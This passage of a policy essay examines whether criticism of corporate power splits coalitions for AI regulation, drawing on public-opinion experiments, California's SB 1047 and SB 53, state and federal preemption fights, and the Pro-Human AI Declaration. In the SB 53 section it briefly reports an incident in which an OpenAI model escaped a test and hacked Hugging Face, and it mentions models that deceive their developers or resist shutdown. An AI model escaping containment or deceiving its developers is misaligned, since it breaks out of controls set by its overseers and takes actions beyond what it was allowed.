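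This weakens one reason for avoiding criticism of companies. Neutral wording made it easier for company heads to sign the 2023 extinction statement, but an executive's warning seems to do little to persuade conservative voters. The evidence is weak, though, because the topline report has no scores or group sizes, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction.

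### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

AI ethics researchers have often complained that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. If that were true of voters, safety groups would hurt their potential allies whenever they warned of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

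Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. The first experiment recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced for ideology.

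Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop. In every experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

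The headlines didn't blame companies, so the experiments don't directly test structural critique. They do suggest that voters can worry about two things at once, which makes a broad coalition easier to hold together. They don't rule out agenda capture, because Hoes and Gilardi analyze only whether extinction risk distracts from present harms, not the reverse. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also points out that their results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike a survey respondent's worry, these are finite, and much of the ethics researchers' complaint was about them.

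### Disliking the remedy

In *Solution Aversion*, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) proposed that conservatives will doubt a danger if they dislike the proposed solution. They told participants that the world would warm by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century and presented a policy to deal with it. Only 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

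In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, supporters of gun control reacted as Republicans had, playing down the problem of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. So an AI coalition that tied itself to a deregulated free market might lose some of the left in the same way.

In their climate experiment, Campbell and Kay varied the remedy but did not tell any participants that oil companies or capitalism were to blame for warming. The result is therefore a reason not to propose remedies that conservatives hate, and it applies to structural critiques only if they make people expect such a remedy. "The companies are racing, so the law should make them report accidents" carries much less of that risk than "the companies are too powerful, so the state should own them".

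Much then depends on which AI policies conservatives dislike. In the dial tests, they grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the dangers, but because they distrusted bureaucracy, they were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation". This is roughly what solution aversion would predict. Engagious also found in the first round that people supported the six measures in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not need to persuade people about extinction to win support for those measures.

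Republicans seem to support penalties for AI companies, at least for harm to children. Toscano and Stone gave each respondent a hypothetical candidate with a randomly chosen party and one randomly chosen position on AI, then asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the states Trump won by the widest margins, Republicans turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, but in Democratic states they favored them. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor at predicting their own votes, but the random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair.

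Another climate experiment tested remedies much closer to what the AI populists want. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked Americans to choose between policy packages whose contents varied at random. Adding affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee to climate policy increased support for the package.

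This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine AI safety with a program for workers. But the main result is an average over the whole public, and as in the hypothetical legislature earlier, average support can rise even as a bill loses votes it needs from one side. People were also judging each package as a whole. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage will prefer the package that includes it, even if linking it to climate doesn't change how dangerous they think climate change is.

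### Radical groups and their moderate neighbors

If structural critics are too radical for most voters, they might still help moderates by making them look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and a preregistered one about climate.

Participants in the animal rights experiment first read about one activist group. Its agenda was either moderate (better conditions on farms and less meat) or radical (an end to all human use of animals). The group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or it set up blockades, doused streets with animal blood and occasionally called for violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

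Radical tactics by the first group raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a longer scale, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates seemed less radical by contrast, and people identified with them more.

A structural critique is closer to a radical agenda than to a radical tactic. Averaged over the two kinds of tactics, support for the moderates was essentially the same whether the first group's agenda was moderate (5.11) or radical (5.15). People identified with the moderates somewhat more when the first group had the radical agenda. These results did not differ by party. The experiment thus gives little reason to think that a group that denounces capitalism would help moderates, but it also found no sign that moderates lose support by being associated with a radical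 agenda.

Support for the first group itself fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. A safety organization might suffer a similar loss if it adopted a sweeping critique of capitalism under its own name, but might not if it only worked in the same field as anticapitalists. This fits Leicht's advice that unions, artists and safety groups should speak separately.

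However, the experiments' design favored the moderates. Participants read about two clearly distinct groups within minutes of each other, which encourages contrast. The experiments also included no opponents trying to link the two groups. Simpson and colleagues note that leaders of a countermovement may deliberately tie moderates to radicals and cancel the benefit. Sriram Krishnan and Garry Tan tied them together after the attack on Altman's house.

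### What polls find by party

Most Republican and most Democratic voters want AI regulated. The poll with the most direct question about corporate power is the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. Respondents preferred, by 69% to 16%, preventing AI monopolies and sharing the benefits broadly to the view that concentration is natural and that policy "shouldn't punish size". The institute doesn't give the party split on that question in its summary, but it reports that neither Trump nor Harris voters gave majority support to fast development and minimal regulation on any issue in the poll.

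In the overall choice between two visions for AI, 80% of respondents picked human control and corporate accountability, and 10% picked speed with light rules. Among Harris voters, 89% chose the first vision, compared with 73% of Trump voters. That 16-point gap is too large to be noise, since the margin of error for each half of the sample is roughly 7 points. So the two groups differed, although large majorities of both chose the same vision and the poll's sponsor presents the result as bipartisan consensus.

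The wording helped to produce those majorities. The first vision also promised protection for children, strong privacy rights and an end to concentrated power, so a voter who wanted only one of these had a reason to choose it. In the second, markets would decide what works. Another question asked whether companies should have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them, which few people would probably support. On monopolies, a Republican who disliked both Google's dominance and antitrust suits had no suitable answer. The result does show that criticism of monopoly doesn't put voters off when it is combined with things they like.

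Toscano and Stone used plainer questions, and some of their respondents complained that the survey favored the industry. About 80% of voters wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. On catastrophes, 70% supported major fines if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if one went rogue and shut down a power plant. The five Republican states in the study tended to be more supportive than the country as a whole. Support was strong among both Trump and Harris voters across the policies.

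These sponsors aren't neutral or entirely separate. The Future of Life Institute published its poll alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Institute for Family Studies and the Seismic Foundation have endorsed. An academic survey without that connection also found little division. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans, and had them choose between hypothetical regulations. Respondents were 12 points more likely to choose rules that put safety first than rules that put innovation first. Left-right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the kind of regulation people preferred.

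They also found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but people who distrusted technology firms were not. This is a correlation across seven countries, not the measured effect of a campaign. Still, it suggests that making voters angrier at technology firms wouldn't make them want AI regulated unless it also convinced them that AI was dangerous.

A European study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), likewise found that people's support for legal rules depended mostly on whether they thought existing EU regulation went far enough, and less on partisan cues. In the United States, however, Anderson and Bishop of the Pew Research Center, whom Battiston and colleagues cite, reported in November 2025 that Republicans and Democrats had become equally concerned about AI in daily life but still differed over regulation.

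All these surveys measure opinion at an early stage, and it could still polarize as opinion on climate did. *Their Economy and Our Health*, a study of climate messages, describes how people discount information that conflicts with their identity, so partisans who see the same evidence can end up further apart. The AI experiments mostly remove the cues that would trigger this, for example by using an invented politician with no party or quoting Hawley without naming him.

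### Why voters can't stand in for coalition members

A message test is a reasonable if short-sighted way to look for polarization among voters, but it can't detect a fracture in the coalition, because its samples include hardly any of the coalition's researchers, officials, lawmakers or organizations. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that surveys usually treat the general public, AI experts and elites such as policymakers and chief executives as separate audiences, and there is good reason to do so.

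Elites' preferences may differ from those of voters. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job with everyone else. The high-status group favored safety over innovation less strongly, but favored government over company control more strongly. This group consisted of well-off members of the public, not senators or laboratory directors, so the comparison understates how far a coalition's members may differ from the average voter.

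Answering a survey is also different from signing a public statement. A survey respondent who agrees with an attack on billionaires gives up nothing, and nobody finds out. An engineer at OpenAI who signs a statement making the same attack may have to explain it to a manager, and a conservative group that signs may have to explain it to its donors. Conversely, a Republican senator who privately thinks the attack is unfair may sign because voters at home like it.

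Averages also give no extra weight to the people whose support matters most. Suppose a safety group asks its ten large donors about a joint statement with a union, and nine approve. If the tenth provides 40% of the budget and withdraws, the group will have to dismiss staff. Most of these experiments could not detect a one-point drop among conservative voters or the loss of one donor, but only the loss of the donor can force a group to close an office.

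Surveys don't measure how organizations respond to each other. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* recounts how, from the 1990s, conservative think tanks answered the environmental movement with messages that cast doubt on the science and warned of economic harm. Researchers have linked more than 90% of the books that reject climate change to such think tanks. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* repeats a description of this countermovement as a defense of "the industrial capitalist system" against the charge that it causes serious problems. If that is right, blaming capitalism could provoke a well-funded reaction even though ordinary conservatives were indifferent when they first heard the accusation. But as the climate precedent showed, a threatened industry may fight even if no one blames capitalism.

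To run an experiment on coalition members, researchers would have to ask them to take an action. They could invite several hundred conservative groups, company employees and former officials to sign a letter supporting incident reporting, include a paragraph on corporate power in half of the copies, and compare the number of signatures on each version. They would have to work fast, because the recipients know one another and would soon discover the two versions.

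## Bills that safety, ethics and labor groups backed together

When a California legislative committee considers a bill, its staff publish an analysis that lists the organizations for and against it and quotes some of their letters. The lists show which organizations publicly took the same side. Such analyses exist for two bills on catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first in 2024 and signed the second, milder bill exactly a year later.

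### SB 1047 and its three sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to write it and campaigning for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the benefits of AI to be widely shared.

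The third sponsor had proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster where academics and others could train models without first raising money from investors. Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters for much of its account, reports that "someone made some kind of deal" and that the two sets of proposals became one bill.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed an early version of the bill that April. Before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, developers would have had to decide whether they could rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. If they couldn't, they would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

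The liability rule applied when a model caused serious harm or posed an imminent threat to the public. In the final version, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense.

The sponsors criticized corporate power from the start in making their case for the bill, though they did not denounce capitalism. Economic Security California Action told the committee that AI was "inarguably among America's most concentrated markets", because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. An early version of the bill would have required cloud companies and developers to publish their prices and treat customers equally. The Future of Life Institute warned that private donations could expose CalCompute to the "profit-driven interests of industry leaders".

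Opponents also raised concerns about concentration. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". But it praised CalCompute, the part of the bill that came from the economic-justice group.

Opponents of the bill objected mainly to its duties and penalties. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse a model. It argued that this was impossible for open-source developers, who can't control how their models are used after release. It also warned of criminal liability, a fear with some basis in the bill's early version, which required developers to certify their safety decisions under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected that a model's size was a poor guide to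 its danger and that California was getting ahead of federal policy. All of these objections would have remained even if the sponsors had never mentioned market power.

About 40 organizations supported the bill in April 2024. Most were safety groups and small technology firms, and the only union body was a council of iron workers. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood performers' union, joined later. According to Astral Codex Ten, the union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, although a later open letter dealt more with existential risk. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, observed that some of the actors who backed it dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. This closely resembles Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same rule for unrelated reasons.

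OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, though some AI company staff wrote letters in its favor. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Musk was evidently willing to side with a Hollywood union and a group that complained about concentrated markets. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9.

In the veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Supporters didn't believe this was the real reason. Astral Codex Ten blames rich technology investors to whom Newsom owed favors, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* blames industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Both accounts come from the losing side, but neither describes an ally leaving because of what the sponsors had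 said about corporate power.

After SB 1047's defeat, some supporters warned the industry that anti-technology socialists would write the next bill and that it would be much harsher. Ball urged the safety movement to avoid an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation, and instead to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces on matters like transparency and whistleblowers. In 2025 the safety movement both formed the alliance and narrowed its proposals, and the resulting bill was weaker than SB 1047.

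### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom asked a working group for advice on regulating the most powerful models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the group mostly endorsed policies like the ones Newsom had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability.

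Senator Scott Wiener then put the recommendations into SB 53, which until July had dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers. Encode and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of the most powerful models must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Wiener's office, says the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

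The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed more than 50 supporters that month. They included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and, again, the iron workers. The list also included the Future of Life Institute and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, as well as TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose concerns are closer to AI ethics. Anthropic and the Parents Television and Media Council, which is best known for campaigning against indecency on television, were also listed.

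Despite this wide support, Wiener cut the bill back in early September to satisfy opponents. The committee had passed a stronger version 10 to 0 in July.

| | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could lead to a penalty | Serious harm or an imminent threat | Breaking the disclosure and reporting rules | Breaking the disclosure and reporting rules |
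| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who handle the most serious risks |
| Public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Vetoed | Amended | Became law |

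A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan. Companies also no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use internally. They send the state confidential summaries instead.

One of the less noticed cuts narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July, the definition covered any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and any loss of control that injured someone or damaged property. In the version that passed, both events count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face probably wouldn't meet that part of the definition, but it might count under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

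There is no sign that labor asked for weaker safety rules in exchange for its support. The provisions on catastrophic risk did shrink while more unions joined, which could suggest agenda capture under the earlier test. But the committee says the cuts were meant to address opponents' concerns, and the opponents were business groups.

Labor's gains were modest. Unions fill three of the 14 seats on the body that will plan CalCompute, and the plan has to consider how the cluster could give priority to existing public employees, many of whom belong to SEIU. But the work begins only if the legislature funds it. That may be why this part of the bill was so uncontroversial, and why it is weak evidence of whether companies or conservatives would accept an expensive economic program.

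Supporters of SB 53 criticized the industry in ways that the industry's allies could tolerate. Anthropic made the mildest structural critique of its own industry when it told the legislature that without the bill, AI companies might face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programs to compete. Newsom's working group had compared AI disclosure to that of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about cancer.

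Encode (2025) and 22 other groups, most concerned with children or privacy, were much harsher. They wrote to Newsom that social media companies had "irreparably damaged the lives of an entire generation" and that these companies were now leading the AI race. Newsom signed the bill five days later. The letter shows that a coalition can attack companies' conduct and still win the signature of a governor with close ties to the industry. It is weaker evidence on whether companies will tolerate such attacks, because Anthropic has never run a social network and had already endorsed the bill.

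### Whether transparency unites where liability divides

Liability divided the coalition behind these two bills from most of the large AI companies and, in the end, from the governor, but it doesn't seem to have split the coalition itself. SB 53, which dropped liability, gained the support of the main union federation and passed after SB 1047 had failed. But the iron workers and SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047 while it still had penalties for harm, and safety groups and the economic-justice sponsor supported both bills. Comparing the two lists of supporters also exaggerates how much labor support grew, because the 2024 list dates from one of SB 1047's first hearings.

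Even the industry didn't unite behind transparency. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills. The California Chamber of Commerce moved from outright opposition to opposition unless Wiener amended the bill further. It objected to the new text's fines for "paperwork" errors, its special whistleblower rules for one industry, and the risk that reports would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to a European code or an agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reported that lobbyists made most of these arguments privately in Wiener's office, whereas in 2024 they had fought in public.

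Several other differences between the bills could explain the different results. The most obvious is the working group, since the governor would have found it embarrassing to veto a bill based on expert advice he had commissioned. Besides liability, Wiener had also dropped SB 1047's state board, its required shutdown controls, its ban on some releases and its rule that cloud companies check what their biggest customers were doing. With so many changes, nobody can tell how much difference any one of them made.

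Newsom's stated reason for the 2024 veto does not explain why the two bills had different outcomes, however. He objected that the 2024 bill covered only the largest models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and applies its main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

A Utah bill is better evidence against the idea that transparency unites people. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed an AI Transparency Act for developers of the most powerful models. The bill died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A Republican administration that didn't want states to regulate AI opposed a bill from a Republican in a conservative state. Fiefia then defeated a sitting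 state senator, so the fight doesn't seem to have ended his career.

Liability sometimes has support from both parties. In September 2025 Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin introduced a federal bill that would let people sue AI developers much as they sue the makers of defective products. This is consistent with the polls in which both parties' voters wanted companies to pay for harm to children.

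A transparency rule can also make existing liability law more effective, even though it creates no new liability. As Transformer points out, a company's published safety plan could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. Suppose five developers publish plans, and four promise to test before release whether their models can help with biological weapons. If the fifth skips the test and someone uses its model in an attack, the victims' lawyers can cite the other four plans as the normal standard. Companies that accept disclosure because it seems harmless may no longer think so after the first lawsuit.

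### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. In December 2025, ParentsTogether Action and the Tech Oversight Project organized a letter in which more than 150 parents urged Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. ParentsTogether Action had also supported SB 53.

The act the legislature passed was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days, gave contractors whistleblower protection, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the 72-hour deadline survived, but fines for a first violation are now capped at $1 million. The act takes effect on January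 1, 2027, and New York has opened registration for the companies it covers.

Fines fell from $10 million to $1 million in both states. This suggests that a broad coalition can get a disclosure bill through a legislature, but that the industry then has a chance to weaken enforcement before the governor signs.

Illinois shows that the rules don't have to get weaker from one state to the next. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years before those in the requirement California dropped in September 2025 would have started. The Illinois law is evidence that a rule stronger than disclosure can pass, but it doesn't show whether it passed because of unions or arguments about corporate power.

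### What labor wanted for itself

Unions have their own AI bills, which mostly regulate employers. In 2025 the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It would have required employers to tell workers when software was helping make decisions about them, and to have a person review the evidence before firing or disciplining anyone on the software's recommendation.

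SB 7 passed the legislature, but Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53. He objected that SB 7's notice requirements would apply to businesses that used even harmless software. Both bills included transparency rules, but SB 53's main duties fall on a few very large AI developers, whereas SB 7 would have affected employers all over the state. The number of businesses that have to comply may therefore matter more than whether a bill is about transparency.

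Unions had helped pass the safety groups' main bill, but the unions' own bill failed soon afterward. If the safety groups wanted the alliance to last, they had a reason to help with the next labor bill.

There is some evidence that safety groups have helped labor in return. The Future of Life Institute signed the 2026 letter to Congress about workers, but it signed late, and signing a letter takes less commitment than sponsoring a bill or paying for lobbyists. On this evidence, labor has given more support than it has received, and a union leader could reasonably question the purpose of the alliance.

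Unions might leave the coalition because the safety groups did too little for workers, even if everyone agreed about the companies. This threat differs from the one that critics of structural arguments describe. Astral Codex Ten thought the SB 1047 fight had begun to solve the older problem of trust by showing socialists that people worried about extinction would oppose technology billionaires when they had to. Proof of that independence may be enough to start an alliance, but unions will probably expect votes and money as well.

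### The 2025 moratorium

The largest alliance on AI policy formed to stop a bill. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then rewrote the provision so that states regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money.

Opponents wanted to protect very different laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who defended states' right to protect their residents. The Teamsters opposed it on behalf of workers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to preserve a state law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Safety groups wanted states to remain free to pass bills like SB 53.

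Blackburn first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years, then abandoned it, saying the provision could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell led the effort to remove the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

Anti-corporate arguments were therefore common on the winning side, including among Republicans, but opponents of the moratorium did not need to accept a theory about corporate power. A governor could oppose it because Washington was interfering with states, and a songwriter because it threatened royalties. They also did not need to agree on a replacement. Such a group is easier to keep together than one that has to write a law, since every member only has to prefer the status quo.

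The vote also makes the alliance look stronger than it was. Cruz gave up once Blackburn withdrew and was among the 99, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter says the moratorium "narrowly" failed. The result depended on a few Republicans who had wavered until the last day. Nobody can tell from the final count how many senators were persuaded by the criticism of technology companies.

### Preemption by other means

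*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new preemption language in November 2025, hoping to attach it to the annual defense bill. They failed. On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money.

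The White House followed in March 2026 with a proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed each step. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC's main argument was legal, that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress. EPIC also called the White House plan "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". A conservative who believes in states' rights could accept EPIC's legal argument and ignore its criticism of the plan.

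The pressure had some effect before any court ruled. Colorado's 2024 act was aimed largely at discrimination by automated systems, so it belonged more to the ethics side of the coalition. After Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". As in California, the disclosure requirements survived. Another explanation for the success of transparency rules, then, is that they are what remains after a determined industry, helped here by the federal government, has objected to everything else.

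Six months after Trump's order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

The more serious threat to the state laws was a bipartisan deal in Congress. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

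This looked like a reasonable trade for a safety group, because no state had managed to impose audits that frequent, but several parts of the coalition resisted it. Tech Times called the reaction from labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats a "revolt", and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Both the unions and the safety group opposed the draft, but the unions wanted to save state protections while the safety group wanted stronger federal ones. A sponsor might be able to separate them by strengthening the audits, which might satisfy the safety group but do nothing for the unions.

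Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit state law differently. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI. A union that wanted a new version of SB 7 would lose very little, since that bill was aimed at employers, and a child-safety group would also lose little. The powers states would lose are almost exactly the ones that safety groups had used in California, New York and Illinois.

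In the earlier hypothetical, a committee chair exempted employers and the union lost almost everything. Here the roles are reversed, and the safety groups would need unions and parents to defend state laws that those allies no longer needed themselves. That would test the alliance much more than the 2025 moratorium, which threatened everyone at once. EPIC and other privacy groups might have more reason to stay, because a court that read "developer" broadly could weaken the exceptions.

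The Democrats' victory in the House has made that test less likely, at least in its original form. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any rule that protected people more. A floor is easy to apply when two rules differ by a single number, as with New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15 days, but harder when each rule is stricter in a different way. If a federal law required reports within five days but only for injuries, and a state law allowed 15 days but covered every escape, a judge or an official would have to decide which was more protective.

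## Declarations and events that joined conservatives, unions and safety groups

The Future of Life Institute released the Pro-Human AI Declaration on March 4, 2026, with signatures from Steve Bannon, several unions and campaigners who want to halt AI development. The declaration opposes AI monopolies and bailouts and supports criminal penalties for some executives, so it is the most direct test yet of whether conservatives will sign criticism of corporate power. Conservatives who signed it had to endorse other groups' opinions of technology companies, which opposing the 2025 moratorium had not required.

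### Ninety people in a New Orleans hotel

Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, invited about 90 people to a New Orleans hotel from January 26 to 28. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they arrived. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union staff, and progressives who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president met commentators from Donald Trump's movement. The institute had already tried bringing together a similar mix of people at a meeting in Manhattan.

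Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, says the coalition drafted the text in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped draft the text. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed on positions such as never granting AI legal personhood. Every position in the declaration was approved by at least 94% of those present. That figure covers only the positions that made it into the text, so it doesn't show how much people left out to reach agreement.

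The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures program, called this "a very deliberate design choice". She had noticed at other conferences that corporate interests came to dominate because of their size and funding. The institute had done the opposite in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles from its conference at Asilomar in California.

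The declaration is limited evidence about a fracture because company leaders and researchers weren't invited to the meeting, so they had no chance to walk out. The institute had accepted their absence in advance so that unions and churches would speak freely.

### What the signers say about corporate power

Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles in five groups. Six of them bear most directly on corporate power.

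| Principle | What signers support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No AI monopolies | Avoiding monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger entrepreneurship | Whether to break up any company |
| Shared prosperity | Sharing the economic benefits of AI broadly | Whether to use taxes, wages or direct payments |
| No corporate welfare | No exemptions from oversight and no government bailouts | Whether tax breaks and military contracts count |
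| No regulatory capture | No "undue influence" for companies over the rules that govern them | Whether to limit lobbying or campaign spending |
| Developer liability | Legal liability for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls | How large the damages should be |
| Personal liability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm or banned products aimed at children | Whether the executive must have known of the danger |

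The language suits both sides. A free-market conservative can oppose monopolies because they stifle innovation, and a union can oppose them because they concentrate power. Ralph Nader, who signed, and libertarians both use the phrase "corporate welfare". The two liability principles are much more specific than the one on shared prosperity, perhaps because left and right agree more easily on punishing wrongdoers than on dividing money.

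The declaration doesn't mention capitalism, profit or inequality. It proposes no tax, public ownership or job guarantee, and no bargaining rights for workers, although unions helped write it. Its strongest structural criticism is in the preamble, which warns of a race that is "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines". Only the institute signed the preamble, while everybody else agreed with "the spirit" of the principles. Conservatives therefore signed a criticism of concentrated power rather than of private enterprise, which puts it around the middle of the range of structural critiques.

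There is little sign that the new demands about monopolies and children displaced the safety demands, as one might expect when a safety group organizes the drafting. The declaration's first group of principles would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. It would also require off-switches and forbid systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown. AI ethics researchers had more reason to feel displaced, because the declaration has principles on privacy and on labeling AI-generated content but none on discrimination.

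### Who signed and who didn't

The launch announcement for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and the list of signers on its website include people from most parts of the coalition and some from well outside it.

| Camp | Organizations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
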